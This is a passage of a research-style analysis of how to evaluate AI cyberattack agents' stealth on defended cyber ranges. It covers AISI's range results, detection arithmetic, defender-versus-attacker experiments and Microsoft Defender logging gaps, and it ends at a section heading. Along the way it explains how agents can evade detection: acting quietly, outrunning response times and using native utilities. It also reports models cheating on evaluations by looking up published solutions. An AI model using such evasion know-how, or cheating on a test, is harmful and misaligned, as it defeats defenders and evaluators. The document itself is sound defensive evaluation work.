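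### What AISI measured

The Last Ones is an AISI range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs in April 2026. It was the first model to complete the range, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

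AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs, up from three. With ten runs each, that difference could easily be chance. But the later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, and no earlier model had finished it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs in AISI's first results. AISI's later post gives three of ten and doesn't explain the change.

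AISI acknowledges that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents are not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks, but it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed the same defences as missing. As of late October, no post title or summary on AISI's blog mentioned results from a defended range.

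The range is also easier than a real network for reasons other than its missing defences. The agent starts with access that a real intruder would first have to obtain. AISI also builds each range around a chain of vulnerabilities that leads to the objective, so the agent can be confident that a way through exists.

Some successes may reflect cheating rather than hacking ability. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give an example from a commercial training range, where Opus 4.6 appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags (hidden markers that prove an agent reached a target). The agent had looked up published solutions, which don't exist for a real company's network, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags as legitimate.

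### How small risks of exposure add up

Each action an agent takes on a defended network has some chance of exposing it. If that chance is q for every action, and the actions are independent of one another, the agent's chance of staying undetected over n actions is:

(1 − q)^n

With q at 2%, an agent that takes 32 actions, one for each of AISI's 32 steps, has a 52% chance of staying undetected. But each step is a milestone, and an agent may run many commands and make several failed attempts before reaching it. At nine or ten actions per step, the attack takes about 300 actions, and the chance of staying undetected falls to 0.2%. To have a 50% chance of staying undetected over 300 actions, the agent would have to keep q down to about 0.23%.

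The 2% figure is only an illustration, because nobody can measure q on a range without detectors, and q depends on what counts as detection.

In practice, q varies between actions. Thousands of failed logins are far more conspicuous than one account listing. This variation makes the agent less likely to stay undetected than the formula suggests. If 294 of the 300 actions are impossible to notice and the other six are certain to be noticed, the average is still 2%, but the agent has no chance of staying undetected.

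The actions aren't independent either, and this usually helps the agent. If a defender has no rule for some technique, the agent can use it a hundred times as safely as once. Suppose that half of all networks catch 4% of an agent's actions and the other half catch none. The average is again 2%, but an agent that takes 300 actions now has about a 50% chance of staying undetected, because it always escapes notice on the networks that catch nothing. An average detection rate can therefore mislead an evaluator who doesn't know how much the rate varies between networks.

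The same reasoning applies to AISI's results on computing power. AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. A longer run on an undefended range costs only money, but on a defended range every extra attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice the agent. A larger token budget would therefore probably help less on a defended range, and could even hurt an agent that uses it for easily detected guesses.

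### Whether the response comes in time

An agent can still succeed after a defender notices it. Detection prevents the attack only if containment comes before the agent reaches its objective. Suppose that an agent would succeed with probability S on an undefended network, and that the attack takes T hours. Detections arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and containment follows R hours after the first one. To stop the attack, the defender has to detect it in the first T − R hours. If R is shorter than T, the agent's chance of success is:

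S × e^(−λ(T − R))

If R is as long as T or longer, the response always comes too late and the chance remains S.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of undefended runs, as the later version of Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. Its attack takes three hours, and defenders detect it at an average rate of 0.5 detections per hour. If they need one hour to respond, only a detection in the first two hours can stop the attack. The chance of no detection in that time is e^(−1), or about 37%, so the agent succeeds about 0.6 × 0.37 = 22% of the time. If they need four hours, the agent still succeeds 60% of the time, however good their detection is, because the attack ends before they can respond. The table applies the same formula to shorter and longer attacks.

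| Response time | 1-hour attack | 3-hour attack | 12-hour attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 41% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 4 hours | 60% | 60% | 1% |

The agent's speed matters even if it doesn't affect how conspicuous each action is. An agent that takes 25 actions an hour, each with a 2% chance of exposing it, takes 75 actions in three hours. If it took the same 75 actions in one hour, defenders would be just as likely to notice it eventually, but those who need an hour to respond would always be too late. The agent's chance of success would go back up from 22% to 60%.

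The detection rate is probably not constant, because agents that start outside a network tend to be easiest to detect at the beginning, when they scan it. If the three-hour attack still averaged 1.5 detections but all of them came in the first hour, defenders would have time to complete a one-hour response to any of them. The agent's chance of success would then be 13% instead of 22%.

The formula also assumes that every response works. A defender may block one address while the agent continues from another, or disable an account after the agent has stolen a second one. If only half of timely responses stopped the agent, its chance of success in the one-hour example would rise from 22% to 41%.

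Finally, the formula treats S and T as fixed, although a defence can change both before it detects anything. Changing a network's passwords may stop some attacks and slow others. If new passwords lengthened the attack from three hours to nine, the defenders who need four hours to respond would have five hours in which they could detect it early enough to stop it. The agent's chance of success would fall from 60% to about 5%, even if the defenders got no better at detecting or responding to attacks.

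### The same networks with and without a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of a defender directly by running the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on four simulated networks, first alone and then against a defending model. Two were small networks from MHBench, an open-source test platform, where the attacker tried to capture flags in hour-long sessions. The other two were enterprise and military ranges, where success meant taking full control of machines. The team later used these two ranges in *Synthetic APTs*.

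The experiments on the MHBench networks used three arrangements of defending agents: one agent on a single important machine, a separate agent on every machine, and one central agent with full access to every machine. The table combines the results for Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini as defenders where they were the same or nearly the same.

| Network | Defence | Result without defender | Result with defender | Share of undefended result |
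|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | One machine | 6 flags | 4 flags | 67% |
| MHBench, 6 machines | Every machine, or central | 6 flags | 0 flags | 0% |
| MHBench, 30 machines | One machine | 20 flags | 18 to 21 flags | 90% to 105% |
| MHBench, 30 machines | Every machine, or central | 20 flags | 0 flags | 0% |
| Enterprise range | Opus 4.6 | 11 machines | 6 machines | 55% |
| Enterprise range | alias2-mini | 11 machines | 11 machines | 100% |
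| Military range | Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini | 16 machines | 0 machines | 0% |

In their abstract, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results by saying that defenders "reduce attacker success to 0–55%". Balassone and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, later wrote that defenders reduced success "by 0–55%". The second version is wrong, because several defences reduced it by 100%.

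The first version is right only for the best defence on each network. The 55% comes from the enterprise range, where the attacker took six machines instead of 11. Against weaker defences, the attacker achieved between 67% and 105% of its undefended result, so having a defender did not always reduce the attacker's success.

The study measures defensive success as the share of all flags that the attacker failed to capture, so a defender can get credit without reducing the number captured. On the larger MHBench network, the attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags both without a defender and with one on the management database. The study credits that defender with 33% success.

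### What the defenders contributed

The reduction from 11 machines to six is limited evidence that the defender hindered the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran two undefended sessions on the enterprise range and compared the only run with Opus 4.6 defending to the session in which the attacker did better. In the other undefended session, the attacker also took six machines, although some workstations had crashed and limited what it could do. The attack took about 12 hours in the defended run and about four in the better undefended session. This difference is stronger evidence that the defender hindered the attacker, but it still comes from comparing only two runs.

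On the military range, the attacker had much more time without a defender. It took 16 machines in about 48 undefended hours, spread across several sessions. The researchers ended the two defended runs after roughly seven and five hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took three machines. Comparing those three with the zero it took in the defended runs would be fairer than comparing 16 with zero.

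The defenders' complete successes on MHBench came mostly from prevention. On the smaller network, the central defender secured all six machines within three minutes, whereas the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when the network was undefended. On the larger network, the successful defenders blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. The researchers counted captured flags but did not measure whether staff and customers could still use the servers. A company could rarely keep its servers unreachable for long, and an agent that can't connect to anything can't be tested for stealth.

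The military range gives one clear example of detection and containment working as intended. Opus 4.6 noticed the attacker after 32 minutes, during which the monitoring system raised 4,157 alerts, and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the blocks and failed. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker also took no machines, but the defender never noticed the attacker. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place before the defender arrived, had stopped the attack.

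The enterprise range shows how the simple formula can fail even when the defender has plenty of time to respond. When Opus 4.6 was defending, it noticed the attacker after about two hours, roughly ten hours before the session ended. It changed the network's passwords and blocked the attacker's address. But the log store recorded the commands that changed the passwords, and the defender had left the monitoring system's original login in place. The attacker used that login to read one of the new administrator passwords in the logs and took over the domain.

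alias2-mini was faster, noticing the attacker in about 20 minutes, but it changed no passwords, and the attacker had taken over the domain by one hour and 44 minutes. An evaluator who compared only detection times would have ranked alias2-mini above Opus 4.6, even though it lost almost twice as many machines.

These tests may also overstate how well real defenders would do. As in *Synthetic APTs*, the defending agents had administrator passwords and, on the enterprise and military ranges, a head start. They also knew the network's layout. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their evaluation probably overestimates how effective the defenders were at detection, because the attacker was so noisy.

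### Why an undefended score can also be too low

An undefended range is a fairly accurate model of some organisations' networks. A small company may have nobody to read its alerts, and AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview applies directly to networks like that. A company with security software may still be in this group, since the attacker on the enterprise range turned the security software against the network. AISI doesn't estimate how many real networks are this weak.

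Careful organisations leave openings too. In July 2026, AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used several models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real issues. The models had AISI's permission, so the exercise doesn't show that an intruder could have exploited the mistakes unnoticed, but it does suggest that real networks have weaknesses agents could use.

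An intruder can also attack many organisations and accept that most attempts will fail, a pattern the GTG-1002 campaign fits. An intruder with a 22% chance of success on each of 30 similar networks would expect to break into six or seven. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be over 99.9%. They wouldn't be fully independent, because many companies use the same security products. Even so, a low score against one defended network can still mean a high risk across an industry.

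Agents may also work faster than people can respond, particularly at night or over a weekend, but they may not outpace defensive software. A language model achieved the 16-minute containment on the military range, and some endpoint products block an action the moment they recognise it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders will improve together because they use the same models. The result on their enterprise range is a reason for caution about that argument, because Opus 4.6 both attacked and defended there and the attacker won.

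How noisy an agent is on The Last Ones doesn't show how it would behave if alerts had consequences. It has no reason to be quiet there, and the fastest approach may be to scan everything and try every password. If alerts did have consequences, a quieter approach could be well worth the extra work. An agent that took 600 actions instead of 300 to cut its risk of detection per action from 2% to 0.2% would raise its chance of staying undetected from 0.2% to 30%.

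So far, however, prompting Opus 4.6, the attacker in both studies by the Alias Robotics team, to be stealthy hasn't been enough to make it so. AISI's results suggest that the later Mythos Preview is considerably better at completing attacks, but they don't show whether it is also better at hiding them. Training or a score that penalises alerts might produce quieter behaviour than a prompt does.

A range can also be harder than a real network if it offers fewer routes. AISI scores progress along a planned sequence of steps, and an agent that gets stuck on one step may get no further. On the smaller MHBench network, the attacker found one web server well defended and went through a second server with the same flaw. Large organisations often have many similar machines, so an agent that fails on one may have several others to try.

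Events since the models' release don't settle whether success on an undefended range overstates real-world success. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. Real defences that stop most agents could explain this, but so could developer safeguards that blocked malicious use, slow adoption by criminals, or some intrusions remaining undiscovered.

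An undefended score can even rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose that agent A succeeds in 60% of undefended runs and has a 2% chance of exposing itself with each action, while agent B succeeds in 40% and has a 0.2% chance. Each needs 300 actions to succeed, and the defender contains an agent as soon as it is exposed. Agent A would then succeed about 0.1% of the time and agent B about 22%. The undefended score would correctly rank A as the greater threat to a network with no defender, but B would be the greater threat to this one.

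## How a defended range can measure stealth

Replacing the invented exposure rates of agents A and B with measured ones requires a range with detectors. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI started building its own ranges because most earlier tests were capture-the-flag challenges and few included good monitoring. In these challenges, an agent gets credit for finding a hidden string. Yet he would probably first want to check how well an agent avoids getting caught.

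To measure an agent's stealth, the evaluator needs security software on the targets and also has to know what the agent did, which alerts it caused, and which alerts would have appeared anyway.

### What the range has to contain

Before the first run, the evaluator should write down the defensive products and their versions, the rules that are switched on, the logs that each machine sends, and what counts as detection. The defence also has to be working, since a sensor that has stopped makes any agent look stealthy. Prinos and Brush run seven automated checks before each experiment, partly to confirm that every machine is reachable and still enrolled in Defender.

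A stronger check is to do something so conspicuous that the defence ought to catch it. CISA (2023) describes a similar step in a red-team assessment of a large organisation, where the team first tried to reach sensitive systems and then tried to trigger a security response. If a conspicuous action on a range raises no alert, the lack of alerts about an agent there is not evidence that the agent was stealthy. Sohail's test of simulated agents had this problem, because it also missed the planted C2 beacons.

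The range also needs ordinary user and administrator activity. Without it, every command looks suspicious, and the evaluator can't tell how many false alerts the rules would raise. The lab that Prinos and Brush built has no interactive users, so they left out defences such as web filtering that would have had nothing to act on. They describe the lab as a testbed for choosing security policies, not a full imitation of a company. For measuring stealth, the most important background activity is the kind that resembles an intrusion: remote maintenance, inventory scripts, software that polls a server, and coding agents. This activity should start well before the attack, so that detectors that rely on a baseline have time to build one.

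To match alerts to the agent's actions, the evaluator needs a record of every action, with its time, machine and result. The harness can supply most of this record. Prinos and Brush tag each of the attacker's actions with its ATT&CK technique and then look for Defender records from the same machine within a time window, allowing for reporting delays and clock differences.

Matching alerts to actions within a wide time window produces false matches. Suppose background activity raises six alerts an hour on a machine, and the evaluator accepts any alert within five minutes either side of an action. Each ten-minute window then contains one background alert on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Almost two-thirds of the agent's actions would look detected even if the defence had missed them all. Accepting only one minute either side lowers this to 18%,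 but misses real alerts that arrive late. Matching on the process identifier as well as the time avoids most of the problem. The evaluator can also repeat the matching with the times of the agent's actions shifted by several hours to measure how many matches occur by chance.

The response should follow a written policy, such as isolating a machine 15 minutes after its first high-severity alert. A language model is a more realistic defender, but its responses are less repeatable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave two defending models the same prompt, and they still made very different choices about passwords. The policy should also limit how much the defence can disrupt. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which set AI attackers and defenders against each other, required the defenders to keep services available. That rule would have prevented the defenders on the larger MHBench network from winning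 by making every server unreachable.

After each run, the evaluator has to restore the machines and clear the security product's record of the attack. Prinos and Brush traced their early empty test runs to old alerts, which had raised the machines' risk scores until Defender shut down each new attack almost at once. They now close the alerts, release isolated machines and reset the scores between runs, but they still have to lift one kind of account lockout by hand.

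Finally, the range should have no route to the internet. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI are reason enough to isolate it, and isolation also stops an agent from looking up published solutions. Balassone and colleagues kept their ranges off both the internet and production networks. But a C2 framework needs an outside server to contact, and simulated employees need websites to visit, so the evaluator has to build a small imitation internet inside the range. The harness needs a separate connection to its model that the agent can't use for anything else. Some endpoint products also depend on their vendor's cloud, so an isolated range may have to do without that part of the defence.

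### Four measures of stealth

Time to detection is the simplest measure:

Time to detection = time of the first attributable alert or response − time of the agent's first action

The time to the first alert depends on how fast the model runs, so the evaluator should also report how many actions the agent took before that alert. An agent caught after 200 actions in ten minutes is quieter per action than one caught after 20 actions in an hour.

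Neither figure takes account of progress, and an agent that gives up immediately will raise no alerts at all. Dividing by the work done corrects for this:

Alerts per completed step = attributable alerts ÷ completed steps

An agent that raises 12 alerts while completing 24 steps scores 0.5 alerts per completed step, and one that raises four alerts while completing two steps scores 2. A run with no completed steps has no score, so it is better to add up the alerts and steps from all runs before dividing. The evaluator also has to merge duplicates, because one action can set off several alerts in the same product.

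The next measure works at the level of single actions:

Share of actions detected = actions with at least one attributable alert ÷ all recorded actions

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) used a similar count to assess language models as analysts. The models read records of an attack on a Windows network and listed its steps, which the study compared with a reference timeline of 26 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each recovered 25, while Llama 3.1 70b and a small Cisco model each recovered 21. The models were investigating after the event, with instructions to list attack steps, so they didn't have to notice that an attack was happening. The count also doesn't penalise a model for listing steps that never took place.

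An agent can also lower its share of detected actions by adding harmless ones. If a defence detects five of an agent's 50 actions, the share is 10%. If the agent adds 450 harmless actions, the share falls to 1%, although the defender still has the same five alerts. The defender can't detect some actions, such as cracking a stolen password hash on the agent's own machine, and the evaluator should count these separately.

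The measure closest to what a defender cares about combines success with noise. For a budget of b alerts of a given severity:

S(b) = runs that reach the objective with at most b attributable alerts ÷ all runs

With a budget of zero, S(b) is the chance that an agent succeeds without any alert. As the budget grows, it rises towards the ordinary success rate. The table gives invented results for two agents that each attempt 20 runs.

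| Agent | No alerts | At most 3 alerts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy but capable | 1 run (5%) | 4 runs (20%) | 12 runs (60%) |
| Quiet but less capable | 5 runs (25%) | 7 runs (35%) | 8 runs (40%) |

The ranking of the two agents reverses somewhere between a budget of three alerts and no limit. If the range only records alerts and doesn't respond to them, one set of runs is enough to calculate S(b) for every budget b.

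The right budget depends on how many other alerts the defender has to read. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that triage built around human analysts breaks down as legitimate activity and attackers' noise both increase. Three alerts might expose an intruder at a company that gets few others but go unread at one that gets thousands. An agent could even benefit from raising many low-severity alerts if they distract analysts from a serious one, so S(b) is worth calculating separately for each severity.

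### Runs that end before anyone notices

If a session ends after five hours and nobody has detected the agent, its time to detection is unknown but longer than five hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving it out makes the defence look faster than it was, and recording the detection time as five hours wrongly implies that the agent was detected at the end.

A survival curve uses what the evaluator does know. It estimates the chance that an agent is still undetected at time t by multiplying together the chances of getting past each detection time up to t:

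U(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) for every detection time tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of runs detected at that time, and nᵢ is the number still undetected and under observation just before it. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

Suppose ten runs last up to two hours. Defenders detect four agents, after 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes. One run crashes after 30 minutes, and five agents remain undetected at the end. The curve falls to 9/10 after the first detection and to 9/10 × 8/9 = 80% after the second. The crash leaves seven runs, so the next two detections bring the curve to 80% × 6/7 × 5/6 = 57%. Discarding the crashed run would give 56%, and counting it as undetected for the full two hours would give 60%. The differences are small here because only one run crashed.

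Leaving out undetected agents makes more difference in *Synthetic APTs*. The 13 recorded detection times have a median of 30 minutes and an average of 44, but four more agents went unnoticed for sessions of about five and a half hours. Including those four as censored runs raises the median only to 35 minutes, but it raises the average to at least 111 minutes, and the survival curve levels off at 24%. These figures combine two ranges and two defenders and exclude the three runs without a usable time, so they illustrate the method better than they describe any one defence.

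A survival curve can overstate how many agents defenders catch if agents stop once they succeed, because it treats those runs as censored and assumes they would have faced the same risk of detection as the rest had they continued. Suppose four of ten agents finish undetected after 30 minutes, and defenders detect three of the other six after an hour. The curve would put the chance of detection within an hour at 50%, though defenders detected only 30% of the agents. The 50% estimates how many agents defenders would detect if agents kept going after they succeeded. To measure the risk to a victim, an evaluator should treat success as a separate outcome and report how many agents were caught first, how many finished first and how many did neither.

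### An experiment that compares the tools

These measures allow a direct test of whether an agent is easier to detect when it uses a C2 framework. Every run uses the same model and tasks, but three things vary between runs.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Tools | framework only; native utilities only; free choice |
| Instructions | no mention of alerts; the agent learns that alerts lower its score |
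| Response | record only; isolate a machine after one hour; isolate it after five minutes |

This makes 18 combinations. The harness should enforce the choice of tools, because an agent told to avoid a tool may use it anyway. Every agent should start from the same machine with the same stolen account, so that scans and password guesses from outside don't set off the first alerts. Recording should continue until the run ends or the response cuts the agent off.

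Replacing the framework with native utilities will probably change the channel as well as the program. Adding a group in which the framework's implant runs the native utilities would help separate the two effects. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to classify an agent that takes over a management tool such as Velociraptor. The obvious choice is to allow this in the free-choice group and report it separately.

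Altering the framework can also affect detection, so a result for a standard installation applies only to intruders who haven't altered it. The defender's detection rules must stay the same for all groups. Lowering a behavioural rule's threshold would catch more use of native utilities, but background activity would also trigger more false alerts, so the evaluator should publish both the detection and false-alert figures.

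Varying the instructions separates what agents can do from what they tend to do. If agents that can choose their own tools raise fewer alerts only after learning that alerts count against them, they were already able to be quiet but had no reason to be. If the instruction changes nothing, they may not know which of their actions are conspicuous. Scans may also expose every group equally, in which case the choice between a framework and native utilities would make little difference to the first detection.

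Comparing response settings shows whether detection leads to fewer successful attacks. The record-only runs are best for counting alerts, because a fast response ends some attacks before the agent has done much. Evaluators should run the groups in random order over the same days, since commercial products change during a test and can omit records.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose defenders detect 60% of agents that use a framework and 30% of those that use native utilities. The usual standard is a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding this one if it is real (80% power). The number of runs needed in each group is:

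n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two detection rates are p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, and p̄ is their average, 0.45. This gives (1.38 + 0.56)² ÷ 0.09, or about 42 runs per group. Comparing all three groups with one another makes a difference more likely to appear by chance, and a standard correction for that raises the number to 57. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, with almost 390 per group needed to tell 50% from 40%.

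Running each of the 18 combinations 42 times would take 756 runs. An evaluator who only wants the average difference between tools needs 126, because the 42 runs for each tool setting can be spread across the six combinations of instruction and response, with seven runs in each. Prinos and Brush report that an attack by NodeZero takes one to two hours. At that rate, a single copy of the range would need 126 to 252 hours, plus time for resets. Testing whether the instruction changes the difference between tools takes roughly four times as many runs as detecting a difference of the same size between the tools themselves.

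Published results rest on far fewer runs. In AISI's first result for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the model succeeded in three of ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for its true success rate. If a defence detected none of ten runs, the true detection rate could still be as high as 31%. The single runs in *Synthetic APTs* don't show how much the result would vary if the same agent tried again.

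Repeating one task is also no substitute for testing several. Forty-two runs on a network where a single unpatched server leads straight to the objective would give a precise result, but only for attacks through that server. If the advantage of native utilities varies between tasks, an evaluator with a fixed budget of 42 runs learns more from seven runs on each of six tasks than from repeating one task.

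### Existing designs

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations test security products against imitations of known hacking groups. The attack follows a script, so every vendor faces much the same actions, and each product gets separate scores for detection and protection. Prinos and Brush point out that the public results don't disclose which settings vendors changed to improve their scores. Measuring an agent's stealth requires varying the attacker and keeping the product fixed, but these evaluations do the reverse. A scripted attacker also can't change tools after a product blocks it, as Sophos observed even harmless coding agents doing.

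The security company Dreadnode has released an open-source framework in which agents play both attacker and defender. According to Prinos and Brush, it combines a vulnerable Windows network with several agents that attack or investigate, and it has an optional extension for Wazuh. Dreadnode scores the defending agents against what the attackers did, so nobody has to list the expected attacks in advance. Ordinary software identifies what an attacker achieved from the output of the attacker's tools, and claims of success without evidence don't count. In one demonstration, the framework recorded 175 attacker actions and 47 detections. It counted 91% of the actions as detected, so each detection covered more than three actions on average.

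Dreadnode's framework can also replay the logs of a recorded attack at their original speed, which lets an evaluator compare two defenders on the same evidence. The evaluator could use the record of true actions equally well to score the attacker's stealth. But a recorded attacker can't react to a new defence, and the defending agents recommend responses without carrying them out. The framework is therefore a better test of whether defenders understand an attack than of whether they would stop it in time.

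AISI's plans, as Ghanem described them in February 2025, come closest to a range for measuring stealth. AISI chose to run full virtual machines on its own servers instead of a few containers, the lightweight environments that capture-the-flag challenges normally use. This allowed it to include Windows, divide the network with firewalls and install realistic monitoring, so that evaluators could see whether an agent triggered alerts. Ghanem also wanted false leads, and clues on one machine that help only on another, because an intruder in a real company explores without knowing what will be useful, and each wrong turn is another chance to trigger an alert. Evaluators could also study the logs to learn how agents behave and advise defenders on detecting them. The ranges on which AISI has since reported results lack defensive tools.

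*Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises large ranges from SpecterOps, a security company that built some of AISI's ranges. They have known routes to the objective, based on attacks from the company's client work, and SpecterOps compares models' results with human completion rates. Known routes help in counting the steps an agent completes. A human comparison would be valuable for stealth too, since nobody has published how many alerts a skilled person would raise on the same tasks. But SpecterOps describes no detection software or defenders, so the ranges, as advertised, measure an agent's progress but not its visibility.

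### Objections to scoring stealth

A stealth score applies only to the defence used to measure it. A product with a good memory scanner and few behavioural rules would catch implants and miss native utilities, while a product with the opposite strengths could reverse the result. Evaluators can address this by repeating the experiment on at least two defences that differ in this way. If native utilities are harder to detect on both, the finding probably extends to other defences. If the order reverses, the answer depends on the product, which a buyer would want to know. The difference between tools may carry over to a new defence even if the detection rates don't.

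The background activity is harder to get right. In the earlier example, a rule could flag at most about 18 in every million legitimate uses if half of its alerts were correct. To show with 95% confidence that a rule stays within this limit, an evaluator would need about 170,000 legitimate uses without a false alert. At 100 uses per machine per day, as in that example, a range of 20 machines would take 83 days to produce them. No range will run that long for each test, so evaluators should also run the same rules over recorded logs from a real organisation. They can then combine the false-alert rate from those logs with the detection rate from the range.

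Recorded logs can't entirely replace live background activity, because alerts about real work have to compete with alerts about the agent for a defender's attention. Simulated users that follow a script can also mislead, because their timing may be so regular that a person typing would look anomalous. A detector may learn to recognise the simulation instead of the intruder, much as the models of Parssegny and colleagues learned which machines the malicious traffic came from. Staff could do real work on the range for a few days as a check on the scripts.

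Detailed results could also help intruders, since a list of actions that raised no alert shows them how to avoid detection. Evaluators can publish detection rates for broad kinds of behaviour, give vendors the exact commands and the rules that failed to detect them, and wait for a fix before releasing more. Withholding these details partly conflicts with the need to describe the defence, but a public report can still name the products, versions and log sources while independent reviewers check the full list of rules in private.

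The range is harder to make safe than the report. Anyone who can run an agent on it thousands of times and see the alerts can train the agent to raise fewer of them. An evaluator can withhold the alerts until the end of a test, limit the number of attempts, and keep some detection rules out of every practice run. These measures don't stop a capable group from buying the same endpoint product and building its own range. Keeping the results secret would therefore protect defenders less than it seems, and would leave them without the measurements.

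## How commercial endpoint products distort the measurement

All the measures of stealth depend on an accurate record of what the defence noticed and when. Commercial endpoint products are a poor source of such a record, because their makers design the records for analysts who investigate incidents, and because the products can change during a test. Prinos and Brush ran into both problems with Microsoft's Defender XDR over nine days in May 2026. They were comparing two language models as defenders rather than measuring stealth. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, chose which Defender policies to turn on, and NodeZero attacked the lab again after each round of choices.

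### The lab and the twenty attacks

Seven of the eight target machines ran Windows and one ran Linux. They belonged to three Windows domains linked by trust relationships, and NodeZero had to steal credentials and cross between domains to reach every machine. Prinos and Brush ran four paired comparisons. Each pair began with one shared baseline attack, before either model had turned anything on, followed by a separate series of attacks for each model. In total, there were four baseline attacks and 16 later ones.

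NodeZero logged about 2,388 events, or 119 per attack. Defender produced about 207,000, or more than 10,000 per attack. Prinos and Brush call these alerts, but with so many on a network with no users, most are presumably ordinary telemetry.

The two models usually settled on the same three protections. The first is a rule against reading credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that stores them after someone logs in. The second is a rule that blocks programs started through PsExec or Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a built-in administration tool that intruders also use. The third is LSA protection, a separate Windows safeguard for LSASS.

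### One record per process per hour

Defender lets analysts search its raw events, but it leaves out some of the events from these two rules. According to Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity*, the search tool shows only one record per hour for each unique process, with the time of the first event in that hour. Suppose a harmless process triggers a rule at 10:02 and an intruder triggers it through the same process at 10:40. The only record is timestamped 10:02, so the detection seems to come before the attack.

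Counting records could badly mislead anyone comparing a C2 framework with native utilities. Prinos and Brush take a "unique process" to mean one running copy of a program. If they are right, an implant that triggers a rule 50 times in an hour from the same process leaves one record, while an agent that triggers it from 50 short-lived native utility processes leaves 50. The native utilities would appear far noisier, although the rule had matched equally often.

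Neither rule had a recorded block within 60 seconds of a matching NodeZero action, and the median delays were between eight and 24 minutes. Prinos and Brush attribute the delays to the hourly limit. The limit can't fully explain them, because NodeZero started new processes that triggered one of the rules, and a process's first record should still carry the right time. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, because Microsoft says that events reach the search tool almost immediately after the sensors send them.

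Some of the delays may be gaps between unrelated events. If a harmless process produces one record an hour, the nearest record to a randomly timed attack is 15 minutes away on average, which is within the reported range.

A late record doesn't mean the protection was late. Microsoft reports that Defender stopped an attack on one customer's machine within 128 seconds by isolating the machine, though it chose this example to promote the feature. An evaluator would struggle to time that response from the rule records.

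Windows also writes the rule events to a log on each machine, which evaluators can check. Wazuh explains how to collect these logs. Prinos and Brush gathered local logs of firewall and application-control blocks, but they don't list the rule-event log. Microsoft describes the hourly limit only for the search tool, so the local log may be more complete. An evaluator could test this by triggering a rule a known number of times and counting the entries in the search tool and the local log.

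### A rule that mostly caught Windows itself

The credential-theft rule fired 55 times, but NodeZero, which made 370 attempts to extract credentials, could have triggered at most 13 of those. Of the rest, 38 came from svchost, a program that runs Windows services, and four came from software belonging to Azure, the cloud platform that hosted the lab. The 15% obtained by dividing 55 by 370 is therefore not a detection rate.

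Those 13 are hard to classify because they came from system programs that included the command shell and PowerShell, which an intruder could have been using. Prinos and Brush write in one place that the rule fired "predominantly" on harmless activity and in another that it did so "entirely", and the percentages they give also differ. The parent process and command line of each record might show whether it was harmless.

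Microsoft warns that the rule can be especially noisy because many legitimate processes request credentials from LSASS. It also considers the rule redundant on machines with LSA protection, which was on at the end of seven of the eight trials. LSA protection may therefore have stopped some thefts and left the rule nothing to record. Neither rule was ever turned on in one trial, although Prinos and Brush write that every experiment used both. If the 370 attempts include any from that trial, the rule was on for fewer than 370 of them.

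The remote-execution rule looks much better. It fired 47 times against 66 matching actions, and most of the records point to the attacker. WMI processes that NodeZero had started produced 19 of them, command shells produced 12, and NodeZero's own implants produced the other 16. A single rule seems to have caught both native tools and implants. The ratio of 47 to 66, or 71%, isn't a detection rate either, because one action can start several processes and one record can stand for several blocks.

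The two rules fired a combined 102 times, but the paper's breakdown attributes only 51 blocks to them. Prinos and Brush don't explain the difference, though some of it could come from periods when a rule was set to log without blocking.

### Blocks that only the attacker noticed

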